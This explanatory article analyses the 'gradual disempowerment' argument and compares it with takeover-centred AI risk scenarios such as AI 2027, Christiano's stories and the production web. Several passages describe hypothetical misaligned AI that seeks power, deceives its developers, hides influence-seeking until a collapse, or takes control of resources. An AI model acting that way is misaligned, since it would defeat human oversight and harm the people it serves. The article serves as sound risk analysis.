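# Gradual disempowerment as a critique of AI safety planning centred on intelligence explosions and takeover

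## What were AI safety plans built around, and what did the critics say was missing?

Gradual disempowerment is the step-by-step and eventually irreversible loss of human influence over the economy, culture and states as artificial intelligence (AI) replaces people in them. The idea comes from AI safety, a field that studies how AI might cause serious harm and how to prevent it. Much of the field's planning against the worst outcomes had assumed a faster, more visible sequence of AI systems learning to improve AI, a jump in capability, and then a seizure of control. In January 2025 six researchers argued that humanity could lose its future without any of these events.

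Safety researchers call the worst outcomes existential catastrophes. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) defines an existential risk as one where a bad outcome would either wipe out Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. A humanity that survives, even comfortably, but has no say in its future could also meet that definition.

An AI system is aligned to the degree that it does what people want, and misaligned where it does not. Intent-aligned AI is a narrower notion, meaning AI that tries to do what its user or developer wants, which may not suit anyone else. Power-seeking AI pursues control over resources or people as a means to its own goals. Researchers worry about it because a system will usually get further with more resources and with nobody able to switch it off, whatever its goal is. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential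 Risk*, repeats an old example credited to the computer scientist Marvin Minsky, in which a machine told to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics, takes over the Earth's resources to build more computers, without any malice.

Automated AI research means AI systems designing, training and testing new AI systems. If each generation is better at this than the one before, progress may speed up with every round. Very rapid growth in capability through this process is called an intelligence explosion. In *TASRA*, Critch and Russell (2023) trace the worry about it to the mathematician I. J. Good, who warned in 1966 that rapid self-improvement could lead to a loss of control. Many people fear that an intelligence explosion would lead to a takeover, in which AI systems seize control from humans by force, deception or both.

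### From coding agents to takeover

The plans the critics had in mind link these ideas into a chain that begins with coding agents, AI systems that write and run software with little supervision. AI research is largely software work, so an agent that codes well speeds up the research that produces its successor. Eli Lifland, a researcher at the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development, described this first link as a hypothesis on the Lawfare podcast. He and his colleagues imagine a "superhuman coder", an AI as good as the best human programmer and much faster and cheaper, and they expect it to raise research productivity significantly.

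The next step is the intelligence explosion. Faster research produces AI that is good at research as a whole, including choosing what to try next, and each improvement makes the next one come sooner. Within a short time, one developer may have systems far ahead of any others. If those systems are misaligned, they may take control from the developer and then from everyone else. If they do as they are told, control passes to whoever instructs them. This is called power concentration, in which a few people keep or gain control while everyone else loses it.

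Someone who accepts this chain has a fairly clear idea of where to work, because the danger is concentrated in a few companies, their most capable models, and a short period of time. The first task is to test new models for dangerous capabilities, such as helping to build weapons or acting for long periods without human involvement. Another is to oversee the models closely, especially those doing research inside the companies, and to catch deception early. The companies also need protection against theft, since a thief who copies the leading model gains much of its developer's advantage.

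Company practice matches this description, at least in testing. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, sorted commonly discussed catastrophic risks into six kinds. Leading developers typically base their capability tests on three of them: weapons of mass destruction, offensive hacking, and sudden loss of control. Gradual loss of control is a separate risk among the other three. Chin included it because people increasingly regard it as a credible threat. The classification is one researcher's and relies on a statement of shared priorities by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, so it is better evidence of what companies agree to test for than of everything their safety staff think about.

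The best-known account of the whole chain is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a fictional timeline published on 3 April that follows a company called OpenBrain. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, runs the AI Futures Project, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the team's material as a narrative. According to a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, OpenBrain's agents have automated most of its research and development by mid-2027, and progress runs at ten times the former rate. The company then creates Agent-4, a superhuman AI researcher. By the end of the year, the story has reached misaligned superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability.

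*Introducing AI 2027*, a post on Alexander's blog, describes two outcomes at the end of the chain. Misaligned AI could move against humans as early as 2030, once it has automated enough of the economy to survive without them. If the company aligns it, power falls by default to a double-digit number of technology magnates and members of the US executive branch. The dates were uncertain from the start, and while the team was writing, Kokotajlo's median estimate for the intelligence explosion moved from 2027 to 2028, although 2027 remained his single most likely year.

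The order of events in this story matters more to the dispute over gradual disempowerment than the dates do. *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, a later post on the same blog, points out that the explosion happens inside a data centre while the world outside stays as it was. The companies might not even release many new models during it, because they would rather use their resources to go faster. Ordinary firms and governments have therefore handed over fairly little by the time the decisive capability exists. Superintelligent systems then drive wide automation. The critics' scenario instead starts with businesses, ministries and private individuals adopting AI because it is useful to them.

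### The January 2025 paper

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) wrote *Gradual Disempowerment* in response to the older and larger literature from which *AI 2027* also grew, not to *AI 2027* itself, which appeared a little over two months after their paper. Jan Kulveit (Charles University in Prague) and Raymond Douglas (Telic Research) contributed equally as lead authors. Their co-authors were Nora Ammann (Advanced Research + Invention Agency, a British research funder), Deger Turan (AI Objectives Institute and the forecasting platform Metaculus), David Krueger (Mila and the University of Montreal) and David Duvenaud (University of Toronto). In July 2025 they published the argument again as a position paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), a leading conference in the field, under the title *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*.

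Kulveit and colleagues claimed that discussion of AI risk had concentrated on two scenarios. In one, people deliberately misuse AI, for instance in cyberattacks or to build new biological weapons. In the other, misaligned systems act abruptly to gain a decisive advantage, perhaps after a period of deception. The researchers held that these scenarios had motivated most of the work on existential risk from AI. They had in mind technical methods for keeping AI honest or preventing it from using dangerous capabilities, and governance rules and norms for testing models for autonomy, misalignment and other hazards.

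They supported this with a handful of references but no count of papers, budgets or staff, so "most" is a judgement by people who know the field. Chin's account of company testing offers some independent support, as does a definition that Kasirzadeh quotes from the philosopher Toby Ord. Ord defines an existential catastrophe as by its nature a single decisive moment, so a slow loss would hardly count as one. But Kasirzadeh also lists several works that had already moved away from picturing catastrophe as sudden. It seems well supported that the field leaned towards sudden catastrophe. It is harder to say whether this amounts to neglect, since researchers might have known of the slower danger and ranked it lower for good reasons.

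In their alternative account, Kulveit and colleagues apply the word alignment to societal systems as well as to AI. An economy, a culture or a state is aligned to the degree that it produces what people want. They think these systems are fairly well aligned at present, because people deliberately steer them, for example through votes and boycotts (explicit alignment), and because the systems need human work and cooperation to run, and so have to serve people reasonably well (implicit alignment). AI that does the same work better or more cheaply removes the need for people and weakens their means of steering. This can happen without anyone planning it, since firms, governments and individuals each have reasons to prefer AI, and those who hold back lose ground to those who do not. Systems that no longer need people may then drift away from what people want, and drift in one can worsen drift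 in the others. Eventually humans can no longer meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes, and may be unable even to keep themselves alive. None of this requires a sudden jump in AI capability, and Kulveit and colleagues doubt that aligning each AI system with its designers' intentions would be enough to prevent it.

### Earlier accounts of a slow loss

Parts of this were familiar by 2025, as Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge in their survey of related work. Bostrom had described a slow catastrophe in 2002. The AI researcher Paul Christiano described two more in a widely read post, *What failure looks like* (2019), and Critch and Russell included one in their classification of large-scale AI risks. The philosopher Kasirzadeh proposed a general hypothesis about risks that accumulate. These accounts differ on what causes the damage, whether any AI must seek influence, and whether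 a final shock is necessary.

| Account | What drives the loss | Must AI seek influence? | Is a final trigger necessary? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, "whimper" | Evolutionary selection after humans have become something else | No | No |
| Christiano, part I | Optimisation for whatever is easy to measure | No | No |
| Christiano, part II | Influence-seeking behaviour that arises in training | Yes | Usually |
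| Critch and Russell, "production web" | Competition among automated companies | No, though the companies pursue size and market share | No |
| Kasirzadeh, accumulative risk | Many smaller harms that wear institutions down | No | Yes, by definition |
| Kulveit and colleagues | Economy, culture and states stop needing people | No | No |

Bostrom divided existential catastrophes into bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers, and both outcomes of *AI 2027* fit his scheme. A badly programmed superintelligence that annihilates humankind is a bang, and a small group that controls the first superintelligence and imposes its own narrow values on the world is a shriek. A whimper is a slower process in which a "posthuman" civilisation, one that has moved beyond humanity as it now is, arises and then evolves, gradually and irrevocably, until the things people value have vanished or survive only in traces.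 Selection drives the change. In a related case that Bostrom cites, a race to colonise space favours replicators that spend everything they have on sending out more probes over those that spend resources on a good life. He thought such a process might take a long time but still deserved attention early, because it could be impossible to halt once it had begun. The 2025 argument resembles his whimper, but the whimper destroys value after humanity has already been transformed, and it explains little about how living people lose their hold on present institutions.

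Christiano's first story starts with the limits of trial and error, which can reveal what will persuade Bob to vote for Alice but not whether voting for her would help create the kind of society he wants, because nobody can measure that over a short period. Machine learning makes people far better at the first sort of task than at the second, which widens a gap that already exists in institutions. Police forces can reduce reported crime by suppressing complaints, and companies can raise profits by manipulating customers. For a while people notice these problems and correct the measures. Eventually the corrections become too complicated for human reasoning, and people hand them over to systems that also pursue something measurable. No AI in this story seeks power, and Christiano writes that there may be no discrete point at which everyone agrees that things have gone wrong.

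Christiano's second story does involve AI systems that seek influence. Training keeps whatever behaviour scores well, and a system that seeks influence will score well because good performance gains it more influence. Such systems stay useful and look harmless until society could no longer recover from many automated systems failing at once. That failure then probably comes during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. He also allows for a bloodless version, in which military leaders issue an order one day and nothing happens. He expected a very fast rise in capability to bring events closer to the sudden takeover he was arguing against, with the same problems occurring inside one laboratory.

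Both of his stories assume that developers fail to solve intent alignment, which is their largest difference from the 2025 paper. A commenter beneath the post argued that its peaceful tone is misleading, because in either story the AI systems would end up controlling armies that humanity could not defeat. If so, a slow loss of control may end in much the same way as a takeover, despite starting differently.

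The production web is the scenario closest to *Gradual Disempowerment*. Critch and Russell classify risks by who is accountable for them, and this story illustrates their first type, harm for which nobody in particular is accountable. In the story, companies buy software to help managers, then find that it can replace them. This creates two pressures to automate. Companies that automate internally work faster, and already automated companies prefer to deal with one another because the deals close sooner. The second pressure is important because it joins automated mining, construction, transport and manufacturing into a loop that needs no outside input. For some years almost everybody gains. Goods become cheap, and many people who lose their jobs receive generous severance pay. By the time people see that the companies no longer serve them, the facilities are too well protected and too necessary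 to shut down, and farmland, drinking water and even atmospheric oxygen are running short.

No AI in the production web schemes to seize anything, but the table's "no" needs qualifying. Critch and Russell give each company a loose mixture of aims (profitability, size, market share and social status), which its software learned by imitating human business leaders. A company that pursues size and market share is seeking influence in an ordinary sense. The story may also end in military conflict if people try to switch the companies off. That conflict would come late, as a result of humans losing control, and humanity could instead perish before organising any defence.

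Kasirzadeh's account is the least like the 2025 argument, despite a superficial resemblance. She proposes an "accumulative" hypothesis, in which smaller disruptions weaken society's resilience until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse, as an alternative to the "decisive" one, in which a single superintelligence causes an abrupt disaster. In her illustration, set in 2040, automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, faked material has ruined public debate, and surveillance has worn away trust and rights. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts the power across three continents. Markets crash, riots spread, countries are too busy with their own emergencies to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

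Human misuse and plain malfunction cause much of the harm in Kasirzadeh's scenario, which does not require an AI with ambitions. However, the scenario does by definition include a trigger. Kasirzadeh describes systems that break, whereas the 2025 paper describes the danger that they keep working, perhaps very well, but no longer need people. These dangers have different warning signs. Someone watching for blackouts, crashes and failing institutions could miss a prosperous economy in which human decisions count for less every year.

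The name itself had a precedent in Eisenpress's *Gradual AI Disempowerment* (2024), a short article for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from technology. It describes companies and political parties that must adopt AI or lose to rivals that do. The AI in his article seeks power, because any open-ended goal, such as increasing sales, is easier to reach with more power. He compares this slow takeover to the way elected leaders have become dictators by removing one check after another. Kulveit and colleagues use nearly the same phrase for a process in which the AI systems need not seek power.

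Accounts of AI risk with no villain and no decisive final event existed before 2025. Kulveit and colleagues describe their paper as a generalisation of earlier work that had looked at the economy, culture or the state in isolation. That seems fair, but it understates one addition. In the production web scenario, regulators fail because they cannot follow what the companies are doing, and better regulation might have prevented the disaster. "Gradual Disempowerment" explains why regulators might stop trying. A government that no longer depends on its citizens for taxes, soldiers and officials has less reason to protect them, and citizens who rely on AI for news and companionship may be less able to demand protection.

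The other new element is that the argument relies on weaker assumptions about AI. Critch and Russell had already warned that harm could come from many systems interacting, or from the misuse of systems that are otherwise aligned, but the companies in their story do end up with objectives at odds with human survival. Kulveit and colleagues hold that societal systems can drift away from human interests even while each AI successfully follows the goals set for it locally. The plans described above could do little about this problem, since a model could pass its tests, deceive nobody and be secure against theft while people still lost their influence over society. The case now rests mainly on the claim that human institutions have served people largely because they needed people, which economists and historians are as well placed to assess as AI researchers, and less on predictions about how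 machines will behave.

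## How could people lose control if no one takes it from them?

The claim that human institutions have served people because those institutions needed them is part of a longer argument. Kulveit and colleagues make six claims, summarized below.

1. Economies, governments and other large societal systems shape the future, and at present they broadly produce what people want, though nothing guarantees that they will. (Empirical)
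2. They do so for two reasons: people steer them on purpose, and they cannot run without human work and thought. (Empirical, including a claim about causes)
3. If they come to rely less on people, both influences will weaken, and what they produce may drift away from what people want. (Prediction)
4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI may chase those rewards more effectively than people do and make the outcomes worse. (Prediction from an empirical starting point)
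5. The systems affect one another, so trouble in one can worsen trouble in the rest. (Empirical about the links, a prediction about their effect)
6. If several of them drift, especially together, people will probably end up disempowered, which would be an existential catastrophe. (Prediction, with a value judgement at the end)

Kulveit and colleagues do not label their claims as empirical claims or predictions, but the two differ in how far anyone can test them. History and economic statistics provide direct evidence about the empirical claims. The predictions are harder to test because they concern a large society running without human labour, which has never happened.

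The list also omits the necessary assumption that firms, governments and private individuals will replace people with AI across most of what they do. Kulveit and colleagues argue for this separately, by describing the pressures to adopt AI in the economy, culture and states, but they put no date or probability on it. Someone could accept all six claims and still doubt that the replacement will go far enough to matter.

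"Gradual Disempowerment" sets a modest standard for an aligned system. Such a system need not be just, and the paper does not claim that present systems satisfy everyone.

### Steering on purpose and being needed

Besides voting and boycotting, explicit alignment includes going on strike, turning down a job one disapproves of and arguing about what schools should teach. Implicit alignment doesn't require people to try to influence anything. A bakery opens early because its customers want bread before work and have wages to spend. A government builds schools partly because skilled workers pay more tax. In both cases people get something they value because a business or government needs their money, work or cooperation.

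Imagine a city government that pays benefits to residents who are ill or out of work. Residents can steer it on purpose by voting out the council, protesting or going to court. They also have protection that nobody designed. Caseworkers can overlook a missing document when a family is plainly entitled to help. Police officers live in the city and may refuse an order to break up a peaceful march. A mayor who wanted to cut off a district that voted the wrong way would need many ordinary employees to cooperate.

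Kulveit and colleagues believe people's control over society is mostly implicit, arising from institutions' need for their work, spending and cooperation. In the economy, boycotts and ethical shopping are rare compared with ordinary purchases and decisions at work. Even a democracy can collect taxes and keep order only because most people comply without force. Autocracies are a clearer case because their subjects cannot vote the rulers out, yet the rulers still need people to staff the security services and have to reckon with coups and uprisings. Kulveit and colleagues add that autocratic governments in South Korea and Taiwan had to invest in education and the rule of law, which helped turn both places into democracies two generations later.

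But being needed has not always protected people. Slave economies depended completely on the labour of people they treated with great cruelty. Dependence gives workers leverage only if they can withhold their work, or if mistreatment makes the work worse. Kulveit and colleagues accept that societies have seized property, revoked rights and committed genocide while still relying on people, but reply that people kept some influence even then, and that systems which failed to meet basic human needs eventually collapsed. This is good evidence that a society cannot survive if it treats its people badly enough, but weaker evidence that institutions treat people well because they need them.

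Most pensioners do little paid work and none serve in armies, yet many democracies treat them generously, partly because they vote. If deliberate policy can protect a group whose labour nobody needs, perhaps it could protect everyone. One possible reply is that pensioners live among workers and officials who have ageing parents and expect to grow old themselves. No country has yet been in a situation where neither employers nor the state need anybody, so it is unknown how much votes would protect people then.

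### The economy

In the present economy, people earn money by working and spend it on what they want, so most supply depends on their abilities and most demand on their wishes. Kulveit and colleagues put consumer spending at around 70 per cent of US gross domestic product (GDP) and describe it as fairly stable. They put the share of GDP that pays for labour at around 60 per cent and call it remarkably stable for over a century.

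Recent data support the consumption figure. YCharts' *US Personal Consumption Expenditures*, which republishes official data, gives 68.18 per cent of GDP for September 2025, almost the same as a year earlier. The share has varied more over the longer term. In FRED's *Shares of gross domestic product*, an annual series from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, it peaks at 81.8 per cent in 1932, then falls to 62.7 per cent by 1941 and below 54 per cent in 1942. A government at war could evidently take a large part of the economy away from consumers quickly, but it still needed them as workers and soldiers, and their share later recovered.

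The labour figure looks less reliable. In the third quarter of 2026 workers received 53.0 per cent of output, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), the lowest share since the series began in 1947. The series covers only nonfarm businesses, which produce about 76 per cent of GDP, so the gap between 60 and 53 can't be read as a fall of seven points. Still, a record low is hard to reconcile with remarkable stability. A news report on GDN Online attributes the decades-long decline mainly to weaker trade unions and the movement of factory jobs abroad, with automation and possibly AI as more recent influences.

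Consumer spending has not fallen along with labour's share of income, which suggests that households have been paying for more of their purchases from other sources, such as investment income, government payments or debt. People's ability to spend may therefore depend less on work than Kulveit and colleagues imply, though whether other income could replace wages entirely depends on who owns the machines.

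Competition is the most obvious pressure to adopt AI. A company that requires human approval for each investment or choice of supplier will lose to one whose AI decides faster and better. AI is also easier to expand than a workforce, because a company can copy a trained system for the cost of the computing power, while a human expert takes years to train. Companies that employ people must also deal with minimum wages, safety rules, social security contributions and income tax, few of which have an equivalent for AI.

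The expectation that AI will replace workers can itself speed up the replacement. A student who thinks AI will do most accounting by the time she graduates has little reason to spend years learning it, and a firm that thinks the same has little reason to train her. Kulveit and colleagues call this anticipatory disinvestment, and it can begin before AI is able to do the job. As skilled accountants become scarcer, firms turn to AI sooner than they otherwise would have.

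Earlier machines also replaced workers, who generally moved on to more complicated tasks. A calculator did the arithmetic, but a person still had to know what to calculate and why. Kulveit and colleagues, drawing on the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, expect AI to take over the complicated tasks as well, which would leave people with no tasks to move on to.

### Why wages might rise before they collapse

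People may get little warning of this from their pay. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, modelled how wages change on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI able to perform every task that humans can. They divide all work into small tasks and rank these by how hard they are to automate. At any moment, either machines or people can do the tasks below a certain threshold, but only people can do those above it. The tasks complement one another, so a shortage of any of them limits total output.

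Automation makes the economy more productive, which raises the value of tasks that still require a person, but it also leaves displaced workers competing for a shrinking set of tasks. For a given stock of capital, wages first rise with automation and later fall. Investment can delay the fall because more machines make human workers relatively scarcer, so the outcome depends on how fast capital accumulates compared with how fast automation advances.

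The point at which workers lose that race has a simple form. Let Φ be the share of tasks that machines can do, K the amount of capital and L the amount of labour, in units that make the two equally good at any automated task. Labour stays scarce, and earns more than capital does, as long as

K / L > Φ / (1 − Φ).

Korinek and Suh start their simulations with machines able to do 60.8 per cent of tasks (Φ = 0.608). At that level, labour is scarce if there are more than about 1.6 units of capital per unit of labour, and the simulations start with 4.6. If nobody added any capital, labour would stop being scarce once machines could do about 82 per cent of tasks. At 99 per cent, keeping labour scarce would take more than 99 units of capital per unit of labour. Once labour is no longer scarce, some people have to do work that machines do equally well, and everyone's pay drops to the return on a machine,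 so wages can collapse while there are still tasks that only people can do.

The simulations cover four possible futures.

| Scenario | Automation | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | About 1% of the remaining tasks each year | Rise indefinitely, with output growing about 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | All tasks within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete |
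| Aggressive AGI | All tasks within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Many tasks soon, then a long tail of harder ones | Collapse, then grow again from around year 9 |

With the model's starting values, wages collapse to a little over a third of their initial level and stay there, while in the baseline AGI scenario the economy goes on to grow by 18 per cent a year. Workers' share of output therefore approaches zero. The model has a single household that owns all the capital and does all the work, so it does not show whether anyone would go hungry.

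The results also depend on other assumptions. If society chooses to reserve enough jobs for people, as it might with judges and priests, wages can keep growing even when full automation is possible. But the outlook for workers is worse if production also requires something in fixed supply, such as minerals. In one such simulation, wages peak after about 10 years and labour stops being scarce after 25, even at the business-as-usual pace.

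Kulveit and colleagues' own illustration assumes that machines take over every task by a fixed date. The curve shows what would follow from complete automation, not that complete automation will happen. It does show that rising pay would not be good evidence that workers are safe. Forecasts for the next few years look milder. In every case in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, from Anthropic, one of the leading AI developers, pay in cognitive occupations grows more slowly than it would without AI, while pay elsewhere grows faster. This could be the early part of the curve or an ordinary adjustment that doesn't end in collapse.

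### Comfortable or destitute

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of loss. In relative disempowerment, people stay well off but control a shrinking share of resources and decisions. The economy could look successful, with GDP growing quickly and people living comfortably on dividends or state payments even as their share of income from work approaches zero. Meanwhile, AI systems direct more and more of the spending, until nearly all economic activity might go into things like computing infrastructure that serves no human purpose. Kulveit and colleagues still regard this as an enormous loss, because humanity could no longer choose what its resources are used for.

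Absolute disempowerment means that people can no longer secure even basic needs or freedoms. AI-run businesses might outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and suppliers might stop making goods for customers who can no longer pay much. Cognitive work could become so cheap that people have endless entertainment, and perhaps drugs that keep them contented, while food and housing become unaffordable.

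It is less clear why wealthy people would become destitute. Kulveit and colleagues describe the mechanisms but do not estimate how likely this is. The likelihood depends largely on whether people who no longer earn anything can keep what they own, and on whether states would protect them.

### Culture

Kulveit and colleagues use "culture" broadly to include beliefs, values and customs as well as art and media. They borrow from research on cultural evolution, which treats ideas as variants that compete to spread. Some ideas spread because they help the people who adopt them, as a good recipe or a method of settling disputes does. Others spread by exploiting human weaknesses or through coercion. But every idea has so far depended on people to survive and spread. An idea that ruined the communities that held it usually disappeared when those communities lost out to others, which limited how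 harmful an idea could be.

The limit was never strict. Ideologies have driven people to murder, suicide and genocide, and a community can suffer for a long time before a rival replaces it. Kulveit and colleagues call the protection "far from perfect", but their argument requires only that a limit existed and that AI might remove it.

Culture could stop serving people once AI creates, passes on and selects ideas without much human involvement. Ideas that AI systems reproduce easily would then have an advantage, whether or not they benefited people. Kulveit and colleagues offer an early example from 2023, when Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes adopted a volatile, occasionally hostile persona that called itself Sydney. Users shared their conversations with it and newspapers wrote about it, so the persona entered the text companies used to train later models. With a few lines of prompting, models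 from other companies easily behave similarly.

The Sydney persona is a weak example of culture escaping human control, because people wrote most of the posts and articles that made it famous. Commercial developers now usually adjust their public models to suppress the persona, so people also do much of the selecting of which behaviour survives. Still, the episode suggests that a pattern of behaviour can persist from one model to another without anyone intending it.

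People have reasons to bring AI into culture without being forced. Many have no one who offers them endless patience and affection, and AI can supply a version of both, along with cheap tutoring, therapy and stories made to order. As more of social life passes through AI, people who avoid it will be left out of more conversations. Societies do learn to handle new media, as they slowly did with spam and online propaganda, but Kulveit and colleagues worry that AI will produce convincing fakes, clever propaganda and artificial romantic partners faster than people can learn to deal with them.

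Kulveit and colleagues illustrate relative disempowerment in culture with the position of Indigenous peoples in North America. Modern tools have helped many Indigenous artists produce remarkable work and reach a wider audience, yet their cultures remain marginal within the states around them. Human culture as a whole might flourish in the same limited way. AI would make most of what people read and watch, and AI companions would act as colleagues, advisers, therapists and partners. Kulveit and colleagues concede that this is not obviously bad in itself, but they worry that people would be far less able to correct the direction of a culture that began to harm them.

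In absolute disempowerment, culture harms people and they can do nothing about it. Ideologies hostile to humans could survive because they would no longer need human followers. AI-made content could also become so good at exploiting human weaknesses that it reliably overrides people's judgement.

Culture poses a special problem for the whole argument, as Kulveit and colleagues partly acknowledge, because it shapes what people want as well as reflecting it. If AI influences what people want, a survey could find them satisfied with an economy and a government they don't control. Checking whether a system gives people what they want would then show very little. This makes cultural disempowerment harder to measure than falling wages, and harder to distinguish from ordinary changes in taste.

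### The state

Kulveit and colleagues, following the historical sociologist Charles Tilly, argue that states' dependence on their people for taxes, soldiers and officials pushed them to become more responsive. Governments that needed capable workers and motivated armies had reason to provide schools and extend political rights. A government also cannot badly mistreat the groups it recruits soldiers from, since they may overthrow it or stand aside while others do. At every level, the people who carry out orders can question or refuse them.

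AI could weaken all of these ties. If AI produces most of a country's income, most tax will come from AI profits, and spending on people's education will bring in less revenue. Surveillance systems and autonomous weapons could replace much of the police and army. Software could draft laws, interpret them and decide cases, and the law might become too complicated for anyone to understand without AI.

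Governments have strong reasons to replace people with AI. A state that keeps people in charge of its defence or economic planning may fall behind rivals that do not. AI officials could work around the clock, apply rules more consistently and eventually cost less. Rulers also gain control, because AI that works as intended doesn't take bribes, build a rival power base or disobey on grounds of conscience. Citizens therefore lose the protection of officials who might refuse to carry out orders they believe are wrong.

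Relative disempowerment might come with less crime, less petty corruption and better public services. Elections would continue, but politicians would rely on AI for advice on which laws to pass, how to word them and what existing law means. Citizens would find it ever harder to examine or change what the government does. In absolute disempowerment, the state would mainly preserve itself. It may treat human decisions as errors or security risks, and people may struggle to keep even basic freedoms.

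### A city hands over its work

The imagined city shows how sensible decisions could lead to a loss of control. The city has a backlog of benefit claims. An AI system can settle them in minutes, with fewer mistakes than the tired staff, so the council adopts it and keeps a small team for appeals. Claimants get their money sooner, but the city loses caseworkers who could make exceptions and who used to warn councillors when a rule was causing hardship.

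The council next asks AI to draft the whole budget, because the benefits system already predicts demand better than the finance department does. The results are good. Councillors still debate and vote, but the same AI forecasts the effects of any change they propose. After a few years, the city has no accountants left who could produce another forecast, and young people there have stopped training for the job.

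The police adopt AI next because a neighbouring city has used it to cut burglaries, and residents demand the same. Cameras and drones replace most patrols. Crime falls, but few officers remain who could refuse an order, and a system that predicts burglaries can also predict demonstrations.

Over the same period, a large data centre has replaced wages as the source of most of the city's tax revenue. Residents now learn about the council mostly from AI assistants that summarise the news. Then the council's AI drafts a budget that closes a clinic in a poor district and gives the data centre the land and electricity its operator requested. The draft follows the council's own instruction to protect revenue.

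Residents can still vote against the closure. But the councillor who takes up their case has no staff to write an alternative budget, the city cannot afford to lose the data centre, and the employees who might once have delayed the closure have gone. The residents have been disempowered even though nobody set out to take anything from them. Their disempowerment is relative if the council provides decent medical care online instead, and absolute if rents and power prices rise until they cannot afford to live there and no institution will help them.

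The story's weak point is that the council could have turned back. In the first years it could have rehired caseworkers at moderate cost, and a court or national government could have forced it to. The loss becomes permanent only if reversing it always costs more than voters or councillors will pay, and that cost keeps rising as skills disappear. Competition with other cities makes this more likely but not certain. Much also depends on whether the institutions around the city have stayed independent.

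### Does oil money weaken democracy?

Rentier states, which live largely on outside income such as oil revenue, are a partial historical test of what happens when a government depends less on taxing its people. Kulveit and colleagues use them to illustrate how citizens who pay no tax take less part in politics, while the government can use its wealth to keep the army and other powerful groups loyal. They expect states funded by AI to become less responsive to their citizens in the same way.

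*The paradox of plenty and democracy* (Developing World Politics, 2012) surveys political scientists' explanations for how oil wealth can hinder democracy. Governments with oil can keep taxes low and spend freely, which reduces demand for democracy and helps them buy off opponents. Political elites tend to capture the gains from a boom and use them for patronage. Oil money also pays for stronger internal security. Each of these has a plausible counterpart in a state that relies on AI profits.

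Researchers dispute whether oil weakens democracy. The main challenge came from Haber and Menaldo in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2008), where they objected to the usual method of comparing countries. Oil-rich countries may differ from others in lasting ways that also make them authoritarian, so researchers who compare countries can mistake the effect of those differences for the effect of oil. In the published version (2011), Haber and Menaldo identified this as the most serious of several sources of bias. They instead followed each country over a long period and found that dependence on oil and minerals was not associated with weaker democracy.

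In *The big oil change*, Andersen and Ross reanalyse the same data, which run from 1800 to 2006. They accept that Haber and Menaldo might be right about the period before the 1970s, but they find a pronounced resource curse from about 1980. Their explanation is that foreign companies took most of the oil profits until governments in developing countries gained control of them during the 1970s. Ross had earlier argued that oil hinders democracy, so he was partly defending his own position. Even so, the explanation makes sense, because oil can hardly free a government from depending on taxpayers if most of the profits go to foreign companies.

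*Crude Democracy*, a book in a Cambridge series on comparative politics, argues that oil wealth can promote either authoritarianism or democracy, through different mechanisms. One way it might promote democracy is that a government with plenty of oil has less need to tax the rich, who then have less to fear from giving poorer people the vote.

The dispute suggests that AI's effect on a state depends heavily on who receives the profits. A government that taxes or owns highly profitable AI companies could come to resemble an oil state after the 1970s. A government whose citizens pay foreign companies for AI might lose its tax base, gain no new income, and end up dependent on those companies. People would also lose influence over the state in that case, but the rentier analogy does not describe it.

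The oil studies, including Andersen and Ross's, also deal mainly with whether authoritarian countries become democratic, rather than with the decay of established democracies that Kulveit and colleagues fear. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. The oil evidence therefore moderately supports the idea that independent income helps undemocratic governments survive, but gives much less support to the idea that it would undo a working democracy.

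In another respect, the comparison with oil states is too mild. An oil state can do without much of its people's tax, but it still needs human soldiers, police and officials, any of whom may refuse to cooperate. Kulveit and colleagues describe a state that could eventually do without them too, which no oil state has ever been able to do.

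## Would the economy, culture and the state correct one another?

A state that can do without its people is less alarming if something else would restrain it. Governments have often restrained markets, for instance by banning child labour and breaking up monopolies. Voters and courts restrain governments, and the public can turn against both companies and ministers. So if AI caused one of these systems to drift from what people want, the others might correct it.

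Kulveit and colleagues give three reasons to doubt that the economy, culture and the state would correct one another. Influence between systems can harm people as well as help them. Using one system to repair another makes people more dependent on the system doing the repairs. And the incentives to replace people with AI exist in all three, so the system people are counting on may have the same problem.

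### Influence that helps and influence that harms

"Gradual Disempowerment" uses tobacco lobbying as its example of harmful influence. Cigarette companies spent some of their large profits persuading governments not to pass laws that would have protected smokers. A failing in the economy spread to the state, which was supposed to correct it.

But smoking fell a long way in many rich countries after doctors published evidence of the harm and governments raised taxes and restricted advertising. This happened against the wishes of a rich and determined tobacco industry, though it took decades and a great many people died in the meantime. The case suggests that correction can be very slow, not that it fails.

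Kulveit and colleagues therefore need a reason to think AI would favour the harmful kind of influence, and one follows from the rest of their argument. AI makes companies better at lobbying, advertising and fighting court cases. It could give campaigners the same tools, but campaigners also rely on their own incomes, on sympathetic officials and on being able to withhold their work. If AI weakens those advantages, the next dispute like the one over tobacco might last longer or end differently.

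### Paying people out of AI profits

Redistribution is the obvious remedy for lost wages. The state would tax the profits of AI companies and pay the money to citizens, so that nobody goes hungry and everyone shares in the growth. The state would correct a failure in the economy this way, and it would also change how citizens and the state depend on each other.

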